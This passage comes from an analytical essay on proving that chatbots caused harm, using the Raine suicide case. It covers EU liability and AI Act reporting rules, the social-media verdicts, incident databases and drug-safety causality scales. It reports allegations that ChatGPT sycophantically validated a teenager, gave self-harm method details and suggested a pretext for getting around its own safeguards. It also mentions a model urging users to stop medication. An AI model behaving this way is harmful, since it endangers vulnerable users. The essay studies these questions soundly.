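The directive doesn't define "likely", and if a national court takes it to mean more than 50 per cent, the last presumption adds little to the ordinary civil standard. But according to the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, people suing over an AI system needn't explain how its characteristics make causation hard to prove.

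The new rules won't affect *Raine*, and chatbots already on the market remain under the old ones. However, under the recitals, a substantial modification through a software update counts as a new release, so a company that retrains an older model may bring it under the new rules. Under the new rules, a court may presume that a defective chatbot caused an injury, which makes it easier to compensate someone, but the court can do this without finding out which training property was responsible.

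### The social-media verdicts

The closest comparison tested in court is a case about social media design. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the depression and anxiety of a young woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). She said she had started using Google's YouTube at age six and Meta's Instagram at nine.

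Her lawyers had to prove that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. They pointed to features, including endless feeds, that they said would "hook" children, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). They focused on these features because Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's posts. The companies argued throughout the trial that the case intruded on that protection, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

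The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of it to Meta and 30 per cent to Google. It also found that both companies had acted with malice and awarded another $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence, according to the Daily Journal. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

The verdicts show that a California jury can find a product's design to be a substantial factor in a mental illness that has many possible causes. Kaley's lawyers claimed that social media had worsened her difficulties, not that it was the only cause. The 70 and 30 per cent divide the damages, not the causes of her illness. Raine's parents could make a similar argument about their son, who already had suicidal thoughts.

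A feed's design is also easier to separate from its content than a chatbot's sycophancy is from its replies. A company can turn off autoplay without changing the videos, but making a model less sycophantic changes what it writes. However, the chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so a family has a stronger argument that Section 230 doesn't apply. Kaley could also tell the jury how she had used the apps, while Adam Raine's account survives only in his messages and in what other people remember.

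Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on an idea of addiction that experts have repeatedly rejected. If that is right, the plaintiff's case was weak on general causation, and the jury's decision doesn't change that. The verdicts don't bind other courts, and an appeals court could still overturn them.

Later cases have provided little further guidance. *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before the trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled. All four companies then settled with two other teenagers before opening statements in November. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential.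 A company may settle because it expects to lose on causation, but it may also settle to avoid legal costs or the release of embarrassing documents, so these settlements are poor evidence that design features caused the harm.

### Different thresholds for different decisions

The evidence needed to blame a training property depends on what someone will do with the conclusion. Thomson distinguishes the loss from relying on a claim that is false, or mistake-loss, from the loss from failing to rely on one that is true, or omission-loss. Thomson uses them to ask how sure a speaker must be of having a guarantee, but they can also set a threshold for action. If M is the mistake-loss, O is the omission-loss and p is the probability that the claim is true, acting on it has the lower expected loss when

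p > M / (M + O).

In a court case, making a company pay $1 million it doesn't owe is roughly as bad as leaving a family without $1 million it is owed. M and O are then equal, so the threshold is 50 per cent. This is the usual argument for the civil standard of proof. A court may still want individualised evidence, for the reasons above, but it can't avoid the decision by waiting for better research, because the company wins if the court does nothing.

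For a journalist or campaigner, publicly naming the wrong cause is usually worse than holding back. A false accusation can ruin an engineer's reputation, or lead grieving parents to believe that their son caused his own death by getting round a safeguard. Withholding the accusation often does little harm, because the writer can still publish the evidence. If a false accusation would be nine times as bad as withholding a true one, the threshold for naming a cause is 90 per cent confidence.

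A high probability may still not be enough to assign blame. Smith argues that it would be unjust to tell Joe's family and employer that he is a thief just because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen. This applies less strongly to a company, which has no feelings to hurt. A newspaper that had only the relative risk could fairly report that the sycophantic version tripled the rate of hospital stays for mania, but not that sycophancy put this particular man in hospital. With the full log, it could say the evidence strongly suggests that it did.

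A company deciding whether to change its training can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to assign blame. If retraining would cost $2 million and leaving a harmful tendency in place would cause $50 million of harm, retraining is justified once the probability that the training is responsible exceeds 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Enoch and colleagues similarly argue that statistics about a deli with a doubtful record can justify avoiding its sandwiches, even if they don't justify believing that today's sandwich is bad.

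The developer also has the easier task of predicting what will happen to future users, and a relative risk of 3 from a large trial is excellent evidence for that. The replay alone justifies a change, because a model that so readily tells people to stop their medication needs correcting whether or not this man followed its advice. The developer should still test the new version, since it might be worse for some users. M should include that risk and the cost of retraining.

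Because the threshold is so low, a company that changes its training hasn't admitted that the old version hurt anyone. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence, partly so that defendants won't be afraid to make them. But California allows such evidence in strict-liability cases, and two of the Raines' claims rest on strict liability.

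## Recording causal claims in incident databases

Researchers, regulators and journalists who study AI harms often rely on incident databases rather than chat logs or court files. Editors or programs summarise each case in these databases and sort it into categories. In the process, an investigator's conclusion about a death can lose its qualifications, and an untested allegation can look like a finding.

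### How the main collections code *Raine*

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, gathers public reports and groups those about the same event into one numbered incident. AIID's *Incident 1192* (2025) covers Adam Raine's death. Its editor worded the summary cautiously, writing that ChatGPT "allegedly" offered details of methods. The list of companies and victims also begins with "Alleged".

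The codes attached to the entry are worded less cautiously. A program chose them from a classification scheme developed at MIT. They list the entity as "AI", the intent as "unintentional", the timing as "post-deployment" and the type of risk as "overreliance and unsafe use". The scheme defines the entity as whichever one "is presented as the main cause of the risk", so "AI" means that the news reports present the chatbot as the main cause, not that anyone has shown it was. The parents blame decisions that OpenAI made before it released the model, but because the timing is coded as "post-deployment", a researcher who searched for harms arising before deployment would miss their case.

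The AI Incident Database (AIID) also has a taxonomy designed for recording causes, called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). An annotator marks a technical failure as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to what went wrong, or "potential" if it probably did. The annotator can also attach supporting passages and explain the reasoning, which is good practice. But the taxonomy has no label for a cause that is merely possible, and most claims about a chatbot's training are of that kind. The labels also cover only the causes of the AI system's failure, so an annotator who was certain why ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply could mark the failure as known without any evidence that the reply led to a death. AIID's entry for Raine has no GMF labels.

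The tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* uses a language model to classify about 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and severity. It also lists "possible causes identified by the model" for each incident. The Initiative warns that patterns in the data are only indicative, because the reports vary in quality and people submit them voluntarily.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news and uses AI to explain why each one qualifies. It has at least two entries for this death. The summary in the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) describes what the parents allege, but the explanation below it states that ChatGPT's use "has directly or indirectly led to" harm. Some of the automatic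 notes on individual articles go further. One newspaper's headline reports that the parents accuse ChatGPT of giving their son instructions, but the note on that article states as fact that the instructions "directly resulted in the minor's death".

The later entry, the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), no longer describes the causal link as an allegation and states that ChatGPT's use "directly led to severe harm". No court had ruled on causation in the eight months between the two entries. The first entry lists the death under the consumer services and healthcare industries, while the second lists it under media and marketing. The OECD warns readers not to treat either entry as its official view.

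The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Neither term fits a death whose cause is disputed. Anyone who wants to include such a death has to call it an incident, and so assume that the AI system led to it.

The OECD has designed a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists its 29 items, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident. Submitters can call the system a "direct cause" or a "contributing factor", or cite its "failure to act". Other options cover misuse or overreliance, human error, breaches of the law, and anything else they want to specify. Submitters can tick several options, which is an advantage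 over a single cause field because causes can work together.

For *Raine*, the parents might tick "direct cause" and "failure to act", while OpenAI might tick "intentional misuse". The form records who submitted it, but if a journalist ticked all three, both sides' claims would appear under the journalist's name. None of the 29 items records how sure the submitter is. Training mistakes are also hard to classify. Perset and colleagues count an erroneous output as a direct cause, but they treat a developer's mistake in training, such as using flawed data, as human error, which they count as an indirect cause. A reply that was sycophantic because of a badly chosen reward signal fits both categories.

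### What European law makes companies report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Freshfields, a law firm, summarises these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health or certain other outcomes. The Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires a company to report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. If somebody has died, the limit is ten days, and a suspected causal link is enough to require a report.

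The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), an English copy of the draft guidance, applies the but-for test to "the harm in its concrete form". A chatbot that brought forward the death of somebody already at risk by months would therefore meet the test, even if the person might have died later anyway. The draft accepts probable as well as certain links, and indirect as well as direct effects. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared.

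The reporting duty in Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* changes the dates for those rules without mentioning Article 73, so the reporting duty seems to be in force but to cover no systems until December 2027. Even then, a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager uses at home may not count as high-risk.

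Companies such as OpenAI already have a separate duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Neither duty covers Adam Raine's death, which happened in California in April 2025.

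The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office order a company to keep data and documents if the company's AI system runs on its own general-purpose model. The Office can use this power only to check compliance with the Act, but an early order could save the logs and model versions needed to investigate a harm's cause.

A low threshold for reporting makes sense because a regulator needs to hear about possible dangers before anyone has proved them. act legal notes that, according to the Commission, a company doesn't admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident. A database editor should therefore record such a report as the company's suspicion, not as an admission.

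### How drug regulators and air investigators handle cause

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for AI from nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Drug safety and aviation are useful comparisons because specialists in both fields have spent decades recording causes they weren't sure of.

When a patient becomes ill after taking a medicine, assessors in many countries use the WHO-UMC system, a set of six categories from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden.

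| Category | What the assessor needs, in brief |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it responded as expected when the patient stopped the drug and, if necessary, took it again |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the response to stopping was reasonable |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
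| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, which may still arrive |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The distinction between "conditional" and "unassessable" would be valuable for chatbots. An investigator may eventually be able to judge the claim if the company still has the log and the model's weights, but perhaps nobody can once the company has deleted them.

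Naranjo and colleagues published a more mechanical method in 1981. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, and the total determines the category: 9 or more is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. The table shows scores for an invented patient who developed a rash after starting an antibiotic and, for comparison, an invented suicide after months of chatbot use, which the scale was not designed to assess.

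| Question | Rash after an antibiotic | Suicide after chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | Yes, +1 | No, 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | Yes, +2 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | Yes, +1 | Unknowable, 0 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | Not tried, 0 | Unknowable, 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | No, +2 | Yes, −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | Not tried, 0 | Not applicable, 0 |
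| Did the blood contain a toxic amount? | Not tested, 0 | Not applicable, 0 |
| Did it vary with the dose? | Unknown, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Did the person react similarly before? | Unknown, 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | Yes, +1 | Yes, +1 |
| **Total** | **7, probable** | **2, possible** |

If the patient with the rash also had a virus that can cause rashes, the score for the question about other causes would change from +2 to −1. The total would fall to 4, and the category to "possible".

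The score for the suicide is nearly worthless, because changing schools or starting a new video game that year would have scored the same 2 points. The scale works best when a doctor can stop a drug and see whether the patient recovers, which is impossible after a death. An AI database could also use explicit questions, but it would need different ones, such as whether an altered model still gives the reply.

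The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected drug reactions, and has long warned that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the reaction. It also tells users not to calculate how common a reaction is from the number of reports, since many reactions go unreported and some reports are duplicates.

Air-accident investigators reach much firmer conclusions because they have better evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. It usually publishes the basic facts early and a "probable cause" much later, often with contributing factors. Its investigations are meant to prevent accidents, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the Board's conclusions as evidence.

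The NTSB also revises its findings. In 1989 a cargo door opened on United Airlines Flight 811 over the Pacific, and nine passengers died. In its first report, the Board blamed an improperly latched door. After a search team recovered the door from the ocean floor, the Board issued a new report in 1992 and attributed the opening to a faulty switch or wiring. Airlines relying on a database that stored only the first finding would have had the wrong guidance on what to repair.

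### How far raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 80 per cent of cases and would agree on 60 per cent by guessing, kappa is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing.

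In a study by Naranjo's team, six doctors and pharmacists judged 63 suspected drug reactions. When the raters had only definitions of terms such as "probable" and "possible", pairs of them agreed on 38 to 63 per cent of cases, with kappas from 0.21 to 0.40. When they later used the ten questions on the same cases, agreement rose to between 83 and 92 per cent, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.86. The structured questions made the raters much more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because people who follow the same rules can all make the same mistake.

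There is less evidence for AI incidents. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten AIID incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. After the reviewers settled their differences, the researchers compared eight language models with the agreed answers. On the questions about cause, every model matched those answers much more closely than the two reviewers had matched each other.

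This is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts' agreed answers are easier to match than another expert's original codes. Suppose two experts agree on 70 per cent of the codes, then settle half of their disagreements in favour of each. Each expert's original codes then match 85 per cent of the agreed answers. A model that matches 80 per cent of those answers exceeds the 70 per cent agreement between the experts but does worse than either of them.

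The reviewers had to rely entirely on the reports in the database and ignore anything else they knew. That was a fair way to test the models, but when reviewers and models agree on the main cause after reading the same news stories, their agreement shows only that the stories are clear about whom to blame. They could all agree about *Raine* without having seen the full log.

### What goes wrong with a single cause field

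Even when editors are careful to write "allegedly" in an incident summary, the codes tend to omit it. A researcher who downloads AIID's codes for *Raine* without the summary sees "AI" as the entity and no sign that the claim is disputed. Programs can also drop the qualification from ordinary sentences, as happens in the OECD's automatic explanations.

Press coverage is a poor measure of how often something happens or how bad it is. In AIID, Adam Raine's death has eight reports, the case of a 23-year-old Texan whose suicide ChatGPT allegedly encouraged has one, and the case of a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall has 27. Counting incidents instead of reports removes some of this distortion, but an incident that no journalist hears about may never enter the database. Counting the OECD's entries would also count Adam Raine's death twice.

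Counts by cause are easy to misread as rates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. In a hypothetical case, if such failures made up 40 of 100 incidents in one year and 90 of 300 four years later, their share would fall from 40 to 30 per cent, although their number more than doubled. If people also used AI ten times as much, the rate per use would fall by more than three quarters. Judging whether AI has become more reliable requires the rate per use, which an incident database doesn't contain.

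Some causes are easier for outsiders to see. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that use-related issues caused most of them. This may describe the reports accurately but not the underlying causes, because a journalist can usually find out what a user did, and almost never which reward signal shaped the model's answer. If a harm needed both a user's trick and a model's weakness, an editor who can record only one cause will probably record the trick.

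Entries also go out of date. AIID's page is better than most because it links to its revision history and includes a response from OpenAI, but its summary still gives only the parents' side and leaves out the company's claim of misuse. The OECD's 2026 entry, written five months after OpenAI denied causing the death, doesn't mention the denial.

### A record for each causal claim

Most of these errors would be harder to make if editors recorded each causal claim separately instead of recording one cause for each incident. The format below uses graded categories, as in drug safety, supporting passages, as in GMF, and revised findings, as in air-accident investigation.

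| Field | What the editor enters |
|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that names a cause and an effect |
| Claimant | Who makes the claim, and in which document |
| Contrast | The alternative with which the claimant compares events |
| Links | Which steps between training and harm the claim depends on |
| Evidence type | Pleading, excerpt, full log, test of the model, group study and so on |
| Rival causes | Other explanations, and whether they could have worked together with this one |
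| Confidence | A category for each link, with the assessor's name and reasons |
| Status | Alleged, disputed, admitted, settled, decided by a court or withdrawn |
| Date | When somebody last checked the record |
| Revision history | Every earlier version, with the reason for the change |

Confidence and status need separate fields because they can change independently. A company may settle a lawsuit before anyone learns more about the cause, and an experiment may make a claim far more credible without changing the status of the case.

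The confidence categories can follow the WHO-UMC system, with "established" in place of "certain". An assessor should rate each link in the causal chain rather than the whole claim, because one well-documented link can make a weak chain look strong. An assessor who chooses "conditional" should note what evidence is missing, so that the next editor knows what to look for.

*Raine* needs at least three records. The entries below rely on public information as of 5 December 2026.

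| Field | Sycophancy | Relaxed self-harm rules | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | ChatGPT's sycophancy caused Adam Raine's death | OpenAI's weaker rules on self-harm caused his death | His bypassing of the safeguards caused or contributed to his death |
| Claimant | Public commentators; his parents plead it only as one of several features | His parents, in the amended complaint | OpenAI, in its answer to the complaint |
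| Contrast | The same model, but less inclined to validate users | The same model, trained on the 2022 refusal rule | The same model and conversation, without the pretexts |
| Links | Training to tendency, tendency to replies, replies to death | Rules to training, training to replies, replies to death | Pretexts to replies, replies to death |
| Evidence type | Excerpts from the log; OpenAI's statements about a later update; experiments on other models | OpenAI's dated rules; a reported remark by a member of its safety team; excerpts | OpenAI's pleading; the parents' account of a pretext that ChatGPT suggested |
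| Rival causes | Earlier illness; weak refusals; factual information in the replies | Failure to follow the rules in force; safeguards that weaken in long chats; earlier illness | Readiness to answer plain requests; ChatGPT's own suggestion; earlier illness |
| Confidence | Training to tendency: possible. Other links: conditional on the full log and the model's weights | Rules to training: probable. Other links: conditional on the full log and a model trained on the old rule | Both links: conditional on the full log and a replay without the pretexts |
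| Status | Disputed, no ruling | Disputed, no ruling | Disputed, no ruling |
| Date | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| Revision history | First version | First version | First version |

All three claims could be true at once. Misuse is therefore not listed as an alternative to sycophancy, and an editor who later rates one claim as probable shouldn't automatically lower the ratings of the others.

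The claimant field has to distinguish a fact from a causal claim based on it. The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*, an early news item, reports that the parents said their son worked out how to get around the safeguards. If so, both sides accept that he did it, but only OpenAI cites it in its defence as a cause of his death.

The record on the self-harm rules covers both the May 2024 change and the February 2025 change, so it may eventually need splitting. If an editor learned that only the later change had reached the model, they would have to withdraw the claim about the May 2024 change and keep the one about February 2025.

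An assessor would update the records one link at a time as new evidence appeared. Suppose OpenAI replayed the conversations and found that a less sycophantic copy of the model rarely gave the replies in the complaint. The assessor could then raise the rating of the link between the model's sycophantic tendency and those replies to "probable", and would record the date, the test and who ran it. The link between the replies and the death would remain conditional.

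### Cost, expertise and hidden patterns

One objection is that this would take too long. The MIT AI Risk Initiative considers human review increasingly impractical as reports multiply. Careful coding already takes a lot of work. Under *CSETv0*, an older scheme for classifying harms in the AI Incident Database, two annotators worked on every incident, colleagues reviewed their codes, and someone spot-checked a random selection.

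Editors could limit the full format to deaths, serious injuries and cases in which people disagree about the cause. In a hypothetical year with 200 such incidents and three claims per incident, two people spending half an hour each on every claim would need 600 hours in total, or about four months of full-time work for one employee. A case with a long court file would take far longer. A language model could draft the claim, claimant and date from the documents, since these only require accurate reading, but a person would still need to check that it hadn't omitted qualifiers such as "allegedly".

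A more serious objection is that volunteers largely can't judge causation. Professional investigators can't do it from news reports either, but most of the fields don't require it. A volunteer can record that OpenAI blames misuse, quote the passage and note that no court has ruled. They can leave the confidence field blank until someone with relevant expertise and access to the evidence fills it in. A blank is more useful than a guess because it shows other researchers where work remains.

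A database full of disputed claims might also hide real dangers. If every entry is marked "possible" or "conditional", a regulator might overlook a hundred similar complaints about one product, and companies would benefit from the delay. Drug regulators get around this by looking for patterns in unproven reports. They compare how often a complaint appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about others.

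The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose that 30 of 200 records about one chatbot claim that it validated a delusion, compared with 50 of 1,000 records about all the others. The reporting odds ratio is

(30/170) / (50/950) ≈ 3.4.

The complaint is unusually common for that chatbot, which is a good reason to investigate it even if nobody has proved any of the 30 claims. The figure is not a relative risk and can't show how dangerous the chatbot is. A famous lawsuit could raise it by prompting other families to look for the same behaviour and report it. TIME reports that Mylius, one of the researchers behind MIT's tracker, is working with AIID and others on using techniques from disease surveillance to interpret such noisy data.

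Editors can therefore publish the number of claims of each kind alongside the number that an assessor has rated "probable" or better. A regulator deciding what to investigate would start with the full count. Someone writing about the harm chatbots have done to people should use the count of claims rated "probable" or better, which is currently zero for *Raine*.
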